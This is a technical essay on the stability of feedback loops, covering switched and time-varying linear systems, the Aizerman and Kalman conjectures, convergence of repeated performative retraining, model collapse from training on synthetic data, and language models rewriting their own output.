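Their matrices are [0 2; 0 0] and [0 0; 2 0], and all their eigenvalues are zero. Applying either rule twice in a row reduces every state to zero. Alternating them turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), so the state grows by a factor of 4 every two steps. Each rule erases one number and replaces it with double the other, which the next step doubles again if the rules alternate. A provider that rotates between two models, or alternates two configurations in a test, switches rules in this way. Testing each configuration separately would miss such growth. Keeping each rule for at least two steps would prevent it here, and dwell-time conditions extend this idea to other loops.

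The change can also be gradual. Vrabel (2019), in *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems*, gives a standard example, x′ = A(t)x, with

A(t) = [−1 + β cos²t, 1 − β sin t cos t; −1 − β sin t cos t, −1 + β sin²t].

Freezing the matrix at any moment gives the eigenvalues ½(β − 2 ± √(β² − 4)). For β = 1.5 they are −0.25 ± 0.66j, which suggests that solutions decay. But one solution is e^(0.5t)(cos t, −sin t), whose magnitude doubles about every 1.4 time units.

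The matrix shrinks every state at rate 1, stretches it at rate β along one direction, and rotates it at one radian per unit of time. In the frozen system, the stretched direction is fixed, so the state keeps rotating out of it. In the actual system, that direction rotates at the same speed as the state, so a state that starts in it stays in it and grows at rate β − 1.

If the stretched direction rotates at a different speed ω, switching to coordinates that rotate with it makes the matrix fixed, so the pole test applies. For β = 1.5, the loop is stable when ω is below 0.29 or above 1.71 and unstable in between. Vrabel cites a general theorem that guarantees stability when the matrix changes slowly enough, but its bound is extremely cautious, allowing a rotation speed of only about 0.00001 in this example.

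Something similar could happen in a deployed system when people adapt as fast as the provider. If spammers move to a new weakness each time a filter changes, they could keep pushing the system in the direction where it is most vulnerable, even though every version of the filter would have stopped spammers who did not adapt.

A growing influence of one part on another can have the same effect. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) gives the pair x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂e^(2t) and x₂′ = −x₂. Both frozen eigenvalues are always −1, and x₂ decays like e^(−t), but the coefficient e^(2t) grows faster than x₂ decays, so x₁ grows like e^t. A slowly fading error in an AI system could likewise do growing damage if the number of services relying on the system's output rose quickly enough, though real adoption eventually levels off.

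Frozen poles can also give a false alarm. Removing the rotation of the state from Vrabel's example, but keeping the rotating stretch, gives frozen eigenvalues of 0.5 and −1, so the loop fails the pole test at every moment. But the loop is stable if the stretched direction rotates faster than 0.71 radians per time unit, because no state stays in that direction long enough to grow. *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* (Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in systems with many parts whose interactions keep changing.

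### The Aizerman and Kalman conjectures

An analyst who distrusts a single linearisation might check many. Bechhoefer describes a common version, gain scheduling, in which engineers measure the transfer function at a range of operating points and adjust the controller to suit each one. This works for weak nonlinearities but not for strong ones. According to two famous conjectures, checking every linear gain in a range would be enough for a large class of loops.

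The idea had an encouraging precedent in the work of Ivan Vyshnegradsky. In 1877 he linearised a model of a steam engine with a governor by leaving out dry friction, and conjectured that his stability conditions would ensure a return to steady running from any starting state. Kuznetsov and colleagues recount that Andronov and Maier later proved this for the full model with friction.

In 1949 Mark Aizerman considered a loop that consists of a linear part and one nonlinear element φ. Suppose the loop is stable whenever a constant gain k from a certain range replaces φ, and the ratio φ(y)/y always stays within that range. Aizerman asked whether the loop must then return to equilibrium from every starting state. In 1952 Krasovsky found a counterexample with only two state variables, in which some solutions go to infinity. In 1957 Rudolf Kalman proposed a stricter condition that also requires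 the slope of φ to stay within the stable range. For continuous-time loops with up to three state variables, this condition guarantees that the loop returns to equilibrium, but counterexamples exist with four.

In loops that move in steps, Kalman's conjecture already fails with two. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, give an example that is easy to check by hand:

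y(t+1) = 1.8y(t) − 0.81y(t−1) − c(t).

Here y could be a bias in a model's outputs and c a correction. With no correction, both poles are 0.9 and the bias dies away by itself. With a correction of k·y, the loop is stable for every k from 0 to 3.61. Now let the correction be 2.1y, but never more than 2.1 in size. Its slope is 2.1 for small y and 0 for large y, well within the stable range. Small disturbances shrink by 10 per cent a step on average. Yet the values

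1.276, 1.032, −1.276, −1.032

repeat forever, and nearby states approach this cycle. The capped correction sustains an oscillation that would have died out with no correction at all, or with an uncapped one.

The cap makes the effective gain vary. A correction of 2.1 amounts to a gain of 1.65 when y is 1.276 and 2.03 when y is 1.032. Either gain would be safe if constant, but alternating between them keeps the oscillation going, much as alternating between rules A and B did. In *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, Seiler and Carrasco (2020) found nonlinear elements that sustain cycles in the same loop with slopes no greater than about 1.30, just over a third of the safe range for constant gains.

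In another example from Heath and colleagues, the loop is stable as long as the correction has the same cap in both directions. If the cap is 1 in one direction and 2 in the other, a stable three-step cycle appears. Unequal caps can easily arise in practice, because a constant outside push uses up part of the available correction on one side. A loop that was stable in testing could therefore start to oscillate under a constant push that the tests did not include.

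Kuznetsov and colleagues call such cycles hidden oscillations, because no simulation that starts close enough to an equilibrium will reach them. Testers of an AI system face the same difficulty if they keep the strength of users' reactions fixed during each test. The loop may settle at every fixed strength but not when the strength depends on how far the system has drifted.

Nor is it enough to linearise the loop at every possible state. In a loop with one number and a smooth rule, it would be: if the slope is below 1 in size everywhere, any two trajectories move closer together. Citro, Petrillo and Sornette (2026), in *Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator*, show how badly this fails with two numbers. Their loop describes a damped particle on a spring that receives regular kicks, whose strength depends on its position:

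y(t+1) = 1.7076 sin y(t) − 0.9y(t−1) + 1.885.

At every state, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have size √0.9, or about 0.95. The loop has one equilibrium, which is stable. In a grid of starting states, only 44.6 per cent led to this equilibrium, while 18.4 per cent led to repeating cycles and 36.9 per cent to chaos. In the chaotic cases, the distance between nearby trajectories grows by about 10 per cent per step on average. A computer-assisted proof confirms that the loop has chaotic trajectories, but the evidence that they attract nearby states comes from simulation.

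The growth comes from the order in which the loop visits its states. Citro and colleagues recorded 200,000 Jacobians along a chaotic trajectory and multiplied them in three orders, which left their eigenvalues unchanged. In the original order, a small disturbance grew at a rate of 0.103 per step. In random order, it grew faster, at 0.186. When they sorted the matrices so that similar ones were adjacent, it shrank at 0.053, the rate the eigenvalues predict.

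To rule out such growth for every order of the matrices, they calculated the family's joint spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of its matrices can produce. If the kick strength of 1.7076 is replaced by a variable μ, this radius is ½(μ + √(μ² + 3.6)). It is below 1 only when μ is below 0.1, and the loop then returns to its equilibrium from every start. The eigenvalues stay inside the unit circle up to μ = 1.9, and in simulations chaos appeared only above about 1.26. Between 0.1 and 1.26, some sequences of the matrices would produce growth, but those sequences may never occur, because the loop itself determines the order.

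## When does repeated retraining settle down?

A bank's lending model affects its own training data through interest rates as well as refusals. If the model rates some customers as risky, the bank charges them more interest, more of them default, and the next model is trained on those defaults. The retraining map takes a deployed model to the next model, which is trained on the data its predecessor's deployment produced. Retraining settles down if repeatedly applying this map leads to a fixed point, a model that retraining would leave unchanged.

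*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard form and called such a fixed point performatively stable. Philosophers of language use "performative" for an utterance that performs an act, such as "I apologise". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys later research. In one of its examples, a family buys books because a model uses the number of books in a home to predict school success.

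### A model that predicts one number

Suppose the bank's model predicts a single number θ, the default rate of a group of customers. Deploying θ makes the actual rate m + eθ, where m is the rate if the bank predicted no defaults and e is the number of extra points of default that each predicted point causes. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean outcome, so retraining gives

θ(t+1) = m + e·θ(t).

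The equation is the same as the cooking feed's, with a pole at e and a fixed point at m/(1 − e). If m is 7 per cent and e is 0.3, successive models predict 7, 9.1, 9.73 and 9.92 per cent, approaching 10. The model becomes accurate, although the bank's own interest rates cause three of the ten percentage points.

For the navigation app, e is negative, and if it is −1.5 the predictions diverge. Moving only a fraction s of the way towards the newly trained model changes the pole to 1 − s(1 − e). When s is one half, the pole is −0.25 and the predictions converge. Partial updates do not stabilise a self-reinforcing loop with an e of 1.5, because the pole becomes 1 + 0.5s, which exceeds 1 for every positive s. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds the same asymmetry when developers update a model by small gradient steps, which converge for any negative e but not when e is 1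 or more.

Reinforcement requires a different remedy. Hardt adds a penalty δθ² to the squared loss, which divides the right-hand side of the equation by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges if and only if |e| is below 1 + δ. With e = 1.5 and δ = 1, the pole is 0.75 and the model settles at 2m. The outcome is then m + 1.5 × 2m = 4m, so the penalty stabilizes the loop by making the model permanently predict half the actual outcome.

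Hardt also shows how to find e from three successive models. The ratio of the second change to the first is the pole, which for the bank is (9.73 − 9.1)/(9.1 − 7) = 0.3. Few deployed AI loops can be measured this easily, and the estimate is reliable only if m stays the same. If a recession raised m by half a point before the third model was trained, the estimate would be 0.54.

The equation can hold exactly even when people's response is S-shaped. Suppose a model predicts the log-odds of a click, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a click probability p. If deploying a prediction x makes the true log-odds m + ex, then repeated retraining with the usual logistic loss follows the same linear equation. With m = 0 and e = 1.5, ten rounds raise a predicted click probability of 52.5 per cent to 99.7 per cent. The log-odds grow without limit as retraining continues, even though the probability stays below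 100 per cent.

Hardt concludes that with repeated retraining, a recommender that scores many items will eventually rank them by quality, even if a click depends 90 per cent on the platform's ranking and 10 per cent on quality. An item with quality signal q and feedback strength e ends up with the score q/(1 − e), so when e is 0.9 for every item, all scores are ten times the signal and the items are ranked correctly. This depends on the feedback being equally strong for all items. A video with q = 2 and e = 0.5 ends up with a score of 4, while a worse one with q = 1 and e = 0.9 gets 10. Hardt's formula for unequal feedback allows this, and on a real platform some items probably benefit more from a high rank than others.

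### The contraction bound

Most models have many parameters, and nobody knows exactly how people will respond to them. Perdomo and colleagues therefore use upper and lower bounds on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change per unit of change in the model. They measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability.
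- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change.
- The curvature γ is the least rate at which the slope of the loss grows away from its minimum.

"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges to a single stable model, from every starting model, if εβ/γ is below 1. If two deployed models are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr, so at any given model the slopes of the two expected losses differ by at most βεr. The first loss has zero slope at its best model, so the second loss has a slope of at most βεr there. The second loss's slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance, so its own best model lies within (εβ/γ)r of the first. Retraining therefore brings the two models closer together when εβ/γ is below 1.

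Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, which means it shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. A contraction can have at most one fixed point, because applying it to two fixed points would leave the distance between them unchanged.

In the bank's case, ε is |e| and β equals γ, so the theorem gives the same condition as the pole. With more parameters, the theorem's condition can be much stricter than the one the poles give. Suppose retraining follows rule A of the previous section, which turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), perhaps because one part of a model affects the data for another part but not the reverse. This rule can double a deviation's size, so it is not a contraction in the ordinary distance, even though both its poles are zero. The conditions differ because a bound on size must hold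 even if each round's output points in the direction that the next round enlarges most, while the poles reflect where the output actually points.

The contraction bound is conservative, but it covers cases where poles can give the wrong answer. It applies to nonlinear maps without a linear approximation. It also allows the environment to change between rounds, provided that every round's map shrinks distances, measured the same way each time, by at least the same factor. The starting model's influence then dies out, although the model may keep following a moving target. Alternating between two such maps therefore cannot produce the growth seen with rules A and B.

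Data that do not respond to the model reduce the feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that if a fraction α of the data is unaffected, the contraction factor is multiplied by 1 − α. Suppose a self-reinforcing loop has a factor of 1.5. If 40 per cent of its training data come from people the model does not influence, the factor falls to 0.9 and the loop becomes stable. Outside changes in those data can still move the stable point from one round to the next.

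A stable model can be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where the stable model is the worst whenever εβ/γ is above one half. In that case, retraining reliably converges to the worst model when the ratio is between one half and 1. The same can happen to a company that invests θ in a service, earns z per unit invested and has costs of ½θ². The service attracts more users as investment grows, so z = 0.8θ. Each year the company treats the latest z as given and chooses the most profitable investment, which equals z. Investment therefore shrinks by a fifth a year towards zero. But once z adjusts, the profit from investing θ is 0.8θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.3θ², which is lowest at zero.

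Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of the best model, where L is how steeply the loss changes with the data. This bound shrinks as the feedback gets weaker (smaller ε).

### Several models that retrain together

Several companies may train on data that all their models affect, as when trading programs learn from prices that they move. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, describe such a group with a reflexivity matrix Γ, whose entries are

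Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ.

Here aᵢⱼ bounds how much a change in company j's model can alter the slope of company i's loss, and μᵢ is the minimum curvature of that loss. The (i, j) entry of Γ therefore bounds how far company i's next model moves per unit of change in company j's current model. If all companies retrain at once and d lists how much each company's model differs between two histories, then no entry of d(t+1) exceeds the matching entry of Γd(t). When the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, these differences shrink to zero, and the group converges to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

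Earlier tests combined all influences into one number. One of them, for companies that predict single numbers under squared loss, requires the Frobenius norm of Γ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to be below 1. Suppose nine companies form a ring in which each responds only to the one before it, with strength 0.8. The Frobenius norm is 0.8√9 = 2.4, so the ring fails this test. But its spectral radius is 0.8, so it passes the new test and is stable. A disturbance returns to where it started after nine rounds, at 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent, of its original size. A ring of k companies with strength c fails the older test whenever c is above 1/√k, but passes the new one for every c below 1.

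The new test is still conservative because Γ contains only the sizes of the effects, not their signs. Suppose each of two models reinforces itself with strength 0.6, the first rises by 0.6 for each unit of the second, and the second falls by 0.6 for each unit of the first. The poles are 0.6 ± 0.6j, with an absolute value of 0.85, so the pair settles. But every entry of Γ is 0.6, so its spectral radius is 1.2 and the pair fails the test. Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that failing the test does not show that a group is unstable.

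Above the threshold, they prove only a narrow result. For every ε from 0 to 1, they construct a group of companies whose spectral radius is 1 + ε and whose data contain a hidden signal of either +Δ or −Δ. The equilibria for the two signs are 2Δ/ε apart. They also add noise with variance 8Δ²/ε, which is enough to hide the sign for up to 1/(2ε) rounds, even from a learner that sees every company's data. A wrong guess about the sign adds at least Δ²/2 to the loss per round. Over that period, the expected excess loss therefore grows at least linearly with the number of rounds, whatever learning rule the companies use.

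The theorem covers 50 rounds when ε is 0.01 and five when ε is 0.1. With the constant used in the proof, it covers less than one full round when ε is above 0.5. It shows that no guarantee can hold for all groups above the threshold, but many of those groups may still be able to learn.

Below the threshold, a disturbance can grow before it shrinks. Suppose two models follow x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 4y(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t), so both poles are 0.5. A disturbance of 1 in y makes x equal to 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25 over the next five rounds. With yearly retraining, customers would experience an error larger than the original disturbance for at least five years.

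Measuring Γ is the main practical difficulty. Each entry describes how one company's training would change if another company had deployed a different model. Market-wide shocks that change both models at once can be mistaken for this influence. A company can reduce the entries in its own row without measuring them by adding a quadratic penalty that keeps its new model close to a fixed reference. Like Hardt's penalty, this generally also changes the equilibrium.

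### Thresholds and strong feedback

These convergence results require data to change gradually with the model, but institutions often act on a cutoff. Some American school districts predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin that the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

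Retraining never settles in an extreme version of this example, where every student who gets help graduates and every student who does not get it drops out. If the predicted probability of graduation is at most ½, the school helps everyone, everyone graduates, and the next model predicts 1. The school then helps nobody, everyone drops out, and the model after that predicts 0. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, and each of these models is wrong about every student. Perdomo and colleagues introduced this example in abstract form. It has no fixed point and, like the relay loops of the previous section, no useful slope at the switch.

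If people respond continuously and the set of allowed parameters is bounded, a stable model generally exists, but finding it may be hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that the task is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. It is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic, the data respond linearly and each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Without those limits, finding a stable model would only require solving linear equations, so the difficulty comes from not knowing which parameters will end up at a limit. The result describes the worst case for models with many parameters. With one parameter on an interval, repeatedly halving the interval finds a stable model quickly.

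Retraining may also move away from a fixed point that someone has calculated. If e is 1.5 in the bank's equation, Hardt's formula gives the unpenalised fixed point, −2m, from three successive models. The pole is still at 1.5, so any small error will grow with each retraining.

Farina and Perdomo avoid these difficulties by letting the institution choose at random among its past models, which must come from a no-regret algorithm. The average loss of such an algorithm approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and its regret is its total loss in excess of that model's. After T rounds, a uniform random choice among the T models is stable to within Regret(T)/T, however people respond to predictions. This means that no single model would have had a loss lower by more than Regret(T)/T on the data that the random choice produced.

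The school illustrates why the choice of algorithm matters. Mixing the models 0 and 1 from ordinary retraining gives a squared loss of 1, while a constant prediction of ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same data. That mixture is unstable. Now suppose the school trains each model on all outcomes so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the predictions are

0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, …

They approach ½, and the outcomes keep alternating. The average loss approaches ¼, the lowest any single model could achieve on these data, so a mixture of these models becomes stable.

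This form of stability is weaker than a fixed point. The students' outcomes never settle, and whether a student gets help depends on which model the school draws. The method may also need many deployments. For a general convex loss, the margin after T deployments shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000 deployed models. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε here is the margin. This saves many deployments for a model with ten parameters, but not for one with a million. They also show that when the contraction factor is at most 1, the average of the mixture's parameters is itself a single stable model.

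### Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model's outputs can become training data without anyone reacting to them, as when developers collect generated text and images from the web. In 2023 and 2024, Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. retrained models on their own outputs over several generations and found that quality and variety declined. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the distinction this work produced between early model collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, and late collapse, in which its outputs narrow until they no longer reflect the diversity of the original data.

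These findings caused wide concern about the future of training data, but the most severe results came from loops that replaced the whole training set with synthetic data in every generation. The standard mathematical example has the same design. The model is a normal distribution, and in each generation its new mean and variance are estimated only from n samples drawn from the current model.

Let V be the variance, starting at 1, and let n be 101. With the usual unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1, one generation gives

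V(t+1) = X·V(t),

where X is a random factor with mean 1, distributed as a chi-squared variable with 100 degrees of freedom divided by 100. The average variance over many runs therefore follows V(t+1) = V(t), with its pole at exactly 1. The averaged equation looks neutral.

In a typical run, the variance shrinks towards zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a factor X, which typically differs from 1 by about 14 per cent. A rise of 14 per cent followed by a fall of 14 per cent leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance. More exactly, the mean of the logarithm of X is about −0.01, so the logarithm of the variance falls by about 0.01 per generation on average.

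| Generation | Average variance | Variance in a typical run | Runs above the starting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 24% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.007 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 1% |

The average stays at 1 because a few runs reach enormous variances. Almost every developer would own a model that had collapsed.

The noise has this effect because the sampling error is proportional to the variance, so each round of retraining multiplies the variance by a random factor. The average logarithm of that factor determines the outcome, as it did for the team that reviewed a bias at irregular intervals. If sampling added an error of fixed size instead, the variance would wander without a preferred direction.

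The same loop can appear to have different poles, depending on how its spread is averaged. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically. For 101 samples, it falls by about 0.25 per cent per generation, while the standard deviation of a typical run falls by 0.5 per cent and the expected variance does not fall.

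*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the standard deviation goes to zero with probability 1, and that this takes at most a number of generations proportional to the sample size n. The logarithm of the variance falls by roughly 1/(n − 1) per generation, so with a million samples the variance shrinks by about one part in a million each time. No developer will retrain often enough to notice this decline. Sampling noise of this kind is therefore a poor explanation for rapid degradation in a model trained on a very large dataset. Errors that more samples do not remove, such as a model's inability to represent the data exactly, are a more likely cause.

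### Mixing in real data

Including real data in each generation's training set pulls the model back toward the real distribution. Suppose every generation trains on one part real data and λ parts synthetic data, with unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution. The new model then equals the mixture it trains on, so each generation multiplies the difference from the real distribution by the synthetic share, λ/(1 + λ). Hardt derives this rule for language models that predict the next word. This factor is the rule's pole, and it is below 1 for every finite λ.

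Bertrand and colleagues consider models that cannot represent the data exactly. Let ε be the earth mover's distance between the real data and the best available model, α the curvature of the training objective near that model, and L how quickly this curvature changes with the data. They prove that retraining returns to the best model from nearby starts if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < ½.

For a perfect model, ε is zero and the condition requires λ to be below ½, so less than a third of the data can be synthetic. The proof's bound on the size of the loop's linear approximation is much larger than the actual pole.

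| Synthetic data per unit of real data (λ) | Synthetic share | Pole, perfect model | Bound from Bertrand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | no guarantee |
| 9 | 90% | 0.90 | no guarantee |

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) removed the one-third limit on the synthetic share. Its conditions are Lε < α and λ < α/(2Lε). If Lε/α is 0.1, the permitted share rises from 31 to 83 per cent. For a perfect model, the theorem's convergence rate matches the pole in the table. Both theorems apply only near the best model and assume unlimited samples. They also assume that nobody selects which outputs return to the training data, because selection by users moves the fixed point.

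Bertrand and colleagues tested their prediction by repeatedly fine-tuning image generators on a fixed set of real images plus generated ones. Every model they trained on generated images alone diverged. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a diffusion model stayed stable at every ratio up to equal amounts of real and generated images, a wider range than their theorem guaranteed. On a set of faces, the same kind of model was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Reusing the original images could keep a loop stable, contrary to the earlier view that a loop must keep receiving new real data.

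Real data also counter the multiplicative noise. If a tenth of each generation's samples in the Gaussian example are real, the expected variance follows V(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.9V(t), apart from small effects of drift in the mean. The constant 0.1 keeps the variance from collapsing to zero. With 101 samples, the variance still fluctuates by roughly a third around its correct value because each disturbance takes several generations to fade.

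Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, find the same pattern in a general bound on error. If real data make up a share a of every training set, the contribution from i generations of drift is proportional to

(1 − (1 − a)ⁱ)/a.

This is the sum of a geometric series with ratio 1 − a. If a tenth of the data is real, the sum never exceeds ten times the drift of a single generation. As the real share approaches zero, the sum grows in proportion to i.

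### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw away a whole training set. When researchers let data accumulate, training each generation on the new batch and all earlier real and synthetic data, the error stayed bounded. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this design for normal distributions and assume that the developer cannot tell real samples from synthetic ones.

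Take equal batches, of which only the first is real. When each generation replaces the last, every batch adds a similar amount to the expected squared error of the mean, so this error grows in proportion to 1 + 1 + 1 + … When data accumulate, the batch at generation t makes up only 1/t of the pool, and the sum becomes

1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65. Turgeman and Tirer prove that for any batch sizes, and however much synthetic data enters, the squared error of the mean is at most twice that of the first model. Accumulation has a similar effect on the multiplicative noise. With 101 samples per batch, the logarithm of a typical run's variance falls by less than 0.02 in total, instead of 0.01 in every generation.

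The pole test does not explain this difference. Without new real data, both averaged equations are neutral, and accumulation helps only because each generation changes the model less than the one before. The update rule therefore changes from one generation to the next, so the loop has no fixed poles.

Accumulation alone keeps the error bounded, but removing the error requires adding new real data to the pool. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if the shares of the pool made up of new real data at each generation sum to infinity. If every generation adds a batch of the same size, any constant fraction of real data in each batch is enough, however small. The fraction can also decline with the generation number t as 1/log t, but not as 1/√t.

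"Enough" here assumes an unlimited number of generations. Hardt calculates that when all data stay in the pool and a fraction f of every addition is real, the first model's error shrinks in proportion to t^(−f), where t is the number of generations. With f = 0.1, a tenfold reduction requires 10¹⁰ times as many generations. A loop that discarded its old data, with the same fraction of real data, would have a pole at 0.9 and need only 22 generations, though it would remain noisier. Turgeman and Tirer find that convergence is as fast as possible when less than half of each batch is synthetic and slows sharply beyond that. Identifying and removing synthetic data is therefore still worthwhile, even though the loop is stable without this filtering.

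Reports about collapse can disagree because they use the word differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when training uses only synthetic data and says even a small proportion can induce it. *Context Collapse* describes a result in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data stops further improvement. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of natural data would have given. A loop can converge to a fixed model and still meet that definition. Stability depends instead on whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next. It generally does not when training uses enough real data or accumulated data.

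### Networks of image generators

Generative models also train on each other's outputs. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents the models as points in a network, where the weight wᵢⱼ is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j. An amplification factor bᵢ bounds how strongly a change in those data alters model i's next version. The matrix D, with entries bᵢwᵢⱼ, has much the same role as the reflexivity matrix. If the spectral radius of D is below 1, the network returns to a fixed point when it starts nearby.

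Wei and colleagues suggest looking for the cycle with the largest gain, where a cycle's gain is the geometric mean of the entries of D along it. They prove that the spectral radius is at least as large as this gain, but it can be much larger. Suppose four models each draw a quarter of their synthetic data from every model, including themselves, and all have an amplification factor of 1.2. Every cycle has a gain of only 0.3, but the spectral radius is 1.2 because many weak cycles add up, so the network fails the test.

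In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues connected two diffusion models and two flow-matching models, a related kind of image generator, in four different networks. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained on 10,000 images, a mixture of real ones from CIFAR-10 and synthetic ones. In all four networks, image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance, worsened as the synthetic share rose. Shorter cycles reduced the degradation in these experiments but sometimes accelerated it in other experiments with artificial data. The image experiments compare networks and mixing shares rather than estimated spectral radii, so they support the direction of the theory's predictions but don't test whether degradation begins at a spectral radius of 1.

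A network that settles may also make its models more alike. If the four models have different real data, mix evenly and use equal amounts of real and synthetic data, then in theory the variance between their average outputs is at most a quarter of the variance between their real data. Wei and colleagues gave one model all ten image classes and the others two or three each. Diversity mostly declined faster in more densely connected networks. Four isolated models did not show this decline, but they differed because each was unstable. An operator who tracked only diversity could therefore mistake degradation for variety.

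## What does a language model do when it reads its own output?

Retraining changes a model's weights between rounds. A language model can also read its own output while its weights stay fixed. A coding agent can do this for hours, and two chatbots in conversation do it with every turn. In the simplest of these loops, only the text changes from one round to the next.

### Text as a state

A transfer function relates numbers to numbers, but the state of this loop is a text. Two different texts must differ by at least one character, and changing one character can turn "now" into "not". The rule that turns one text into the next therefore has no slope, so it can't be linearised.

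Researchers address this with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Distances between embeddings can shrink or grow from round to round, like the deviations in the earlier loops. But the language model reads the text, not the embedding, so the embedding is not the loop's state, and two texts with nearly the same embedding may lead to different replies. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, adds that classical stability theorems require smoothness conditions that nobody can verify for such a loop.

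Two other features complicate the analysis. Models usually draw each token (a word or part of one) at random from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to many different outputs. In many loops the context also grows every round, so more text can affect each successive step.

Suppose that each text a language model produces replaces the last one as its input, that texts have a maximum length, and that the model always picks the most probable token. There are finitely many possible texts, so the loop must eventually produce one that it has produced before. From then on it repeats itself, either staying on one text or cycling through several. However, the number of possible texts is so large that this could take longer than anyone will ever run the loop. Only experiments can show how soon a loop settles and on what.

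### Repeated rewriting

Tacheny gave a small version of DeepSeek-R1 one sentence about the power of music to connect people. The model applied the same instruction 50 times, each time to its latest output. When the instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning, successive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, on a scale calibrated against human judgements. Similarity to the original sentence levelled off at about 0.75. When the instruction was to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, similarity between successive sentences fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original mostly stayed below 0.2.

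Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory. The paper also defines an oscillatory loop, which moves among a few recurring clusters of meaning, but neither instruction produced one. The detection method may be partly responsible, because it recognises a cluster only where successive texts are at least 0.8 similar, with brief exceptions. A loop that alternated between two opposite sentences would fail that condition at every step and look exploratory. The erratic similarities make a clean alternation unlikely here, but comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier would have tested for it more directly.

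Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, made that comparison for paraphrasing and did find oscillation. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row and measured normalised edit distance, roughly the share of a text that has to change to turn it into another. Their periodicity score is one minus the average distance between texts two rounds apart. It was 0.60 for the largest Llama 3 model they tested, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection".

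The two studies are compatible. The alternating sentences mean nearly the same thing, so the loop appears to have settled when measured with embeddings, but edit distance shows that the wording keeps changing. In linear terms, each round shrinks a deviation in meaning but multiplies a deviation in wording by about −1. An analyst who measures only meaning will miss the oscillation in wording.

A likely cause is that a paraphrase has to differ from its source, and the most probable different wording is often the one the model has just replaced. Consistent with this explanation, the cycle lengthened to three steps when Wang and colleagues required each paraphrase to differ from the previous two texts. The two-step cycle persisted when they made sampling more random and when they rotated among four prompts or four models. Replacing words with synonyms in 5 per cent of the text after each round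 lowered the periodicity score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

Part of the cycle's strength came from the researchers' procedure, which was to generate ten candidates in each round and keep the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random instead reduced the periodicity.

Both experiments infer long-run behaviour from short runs. Tacheny acknowledges that the output could still leave the cluster after 50 rounds. The number of clusters also depends on the threshold. The same 50 rewritten sentences formed five clusters at fine resolution, two at intermediate resolution and one at coarse resolution.

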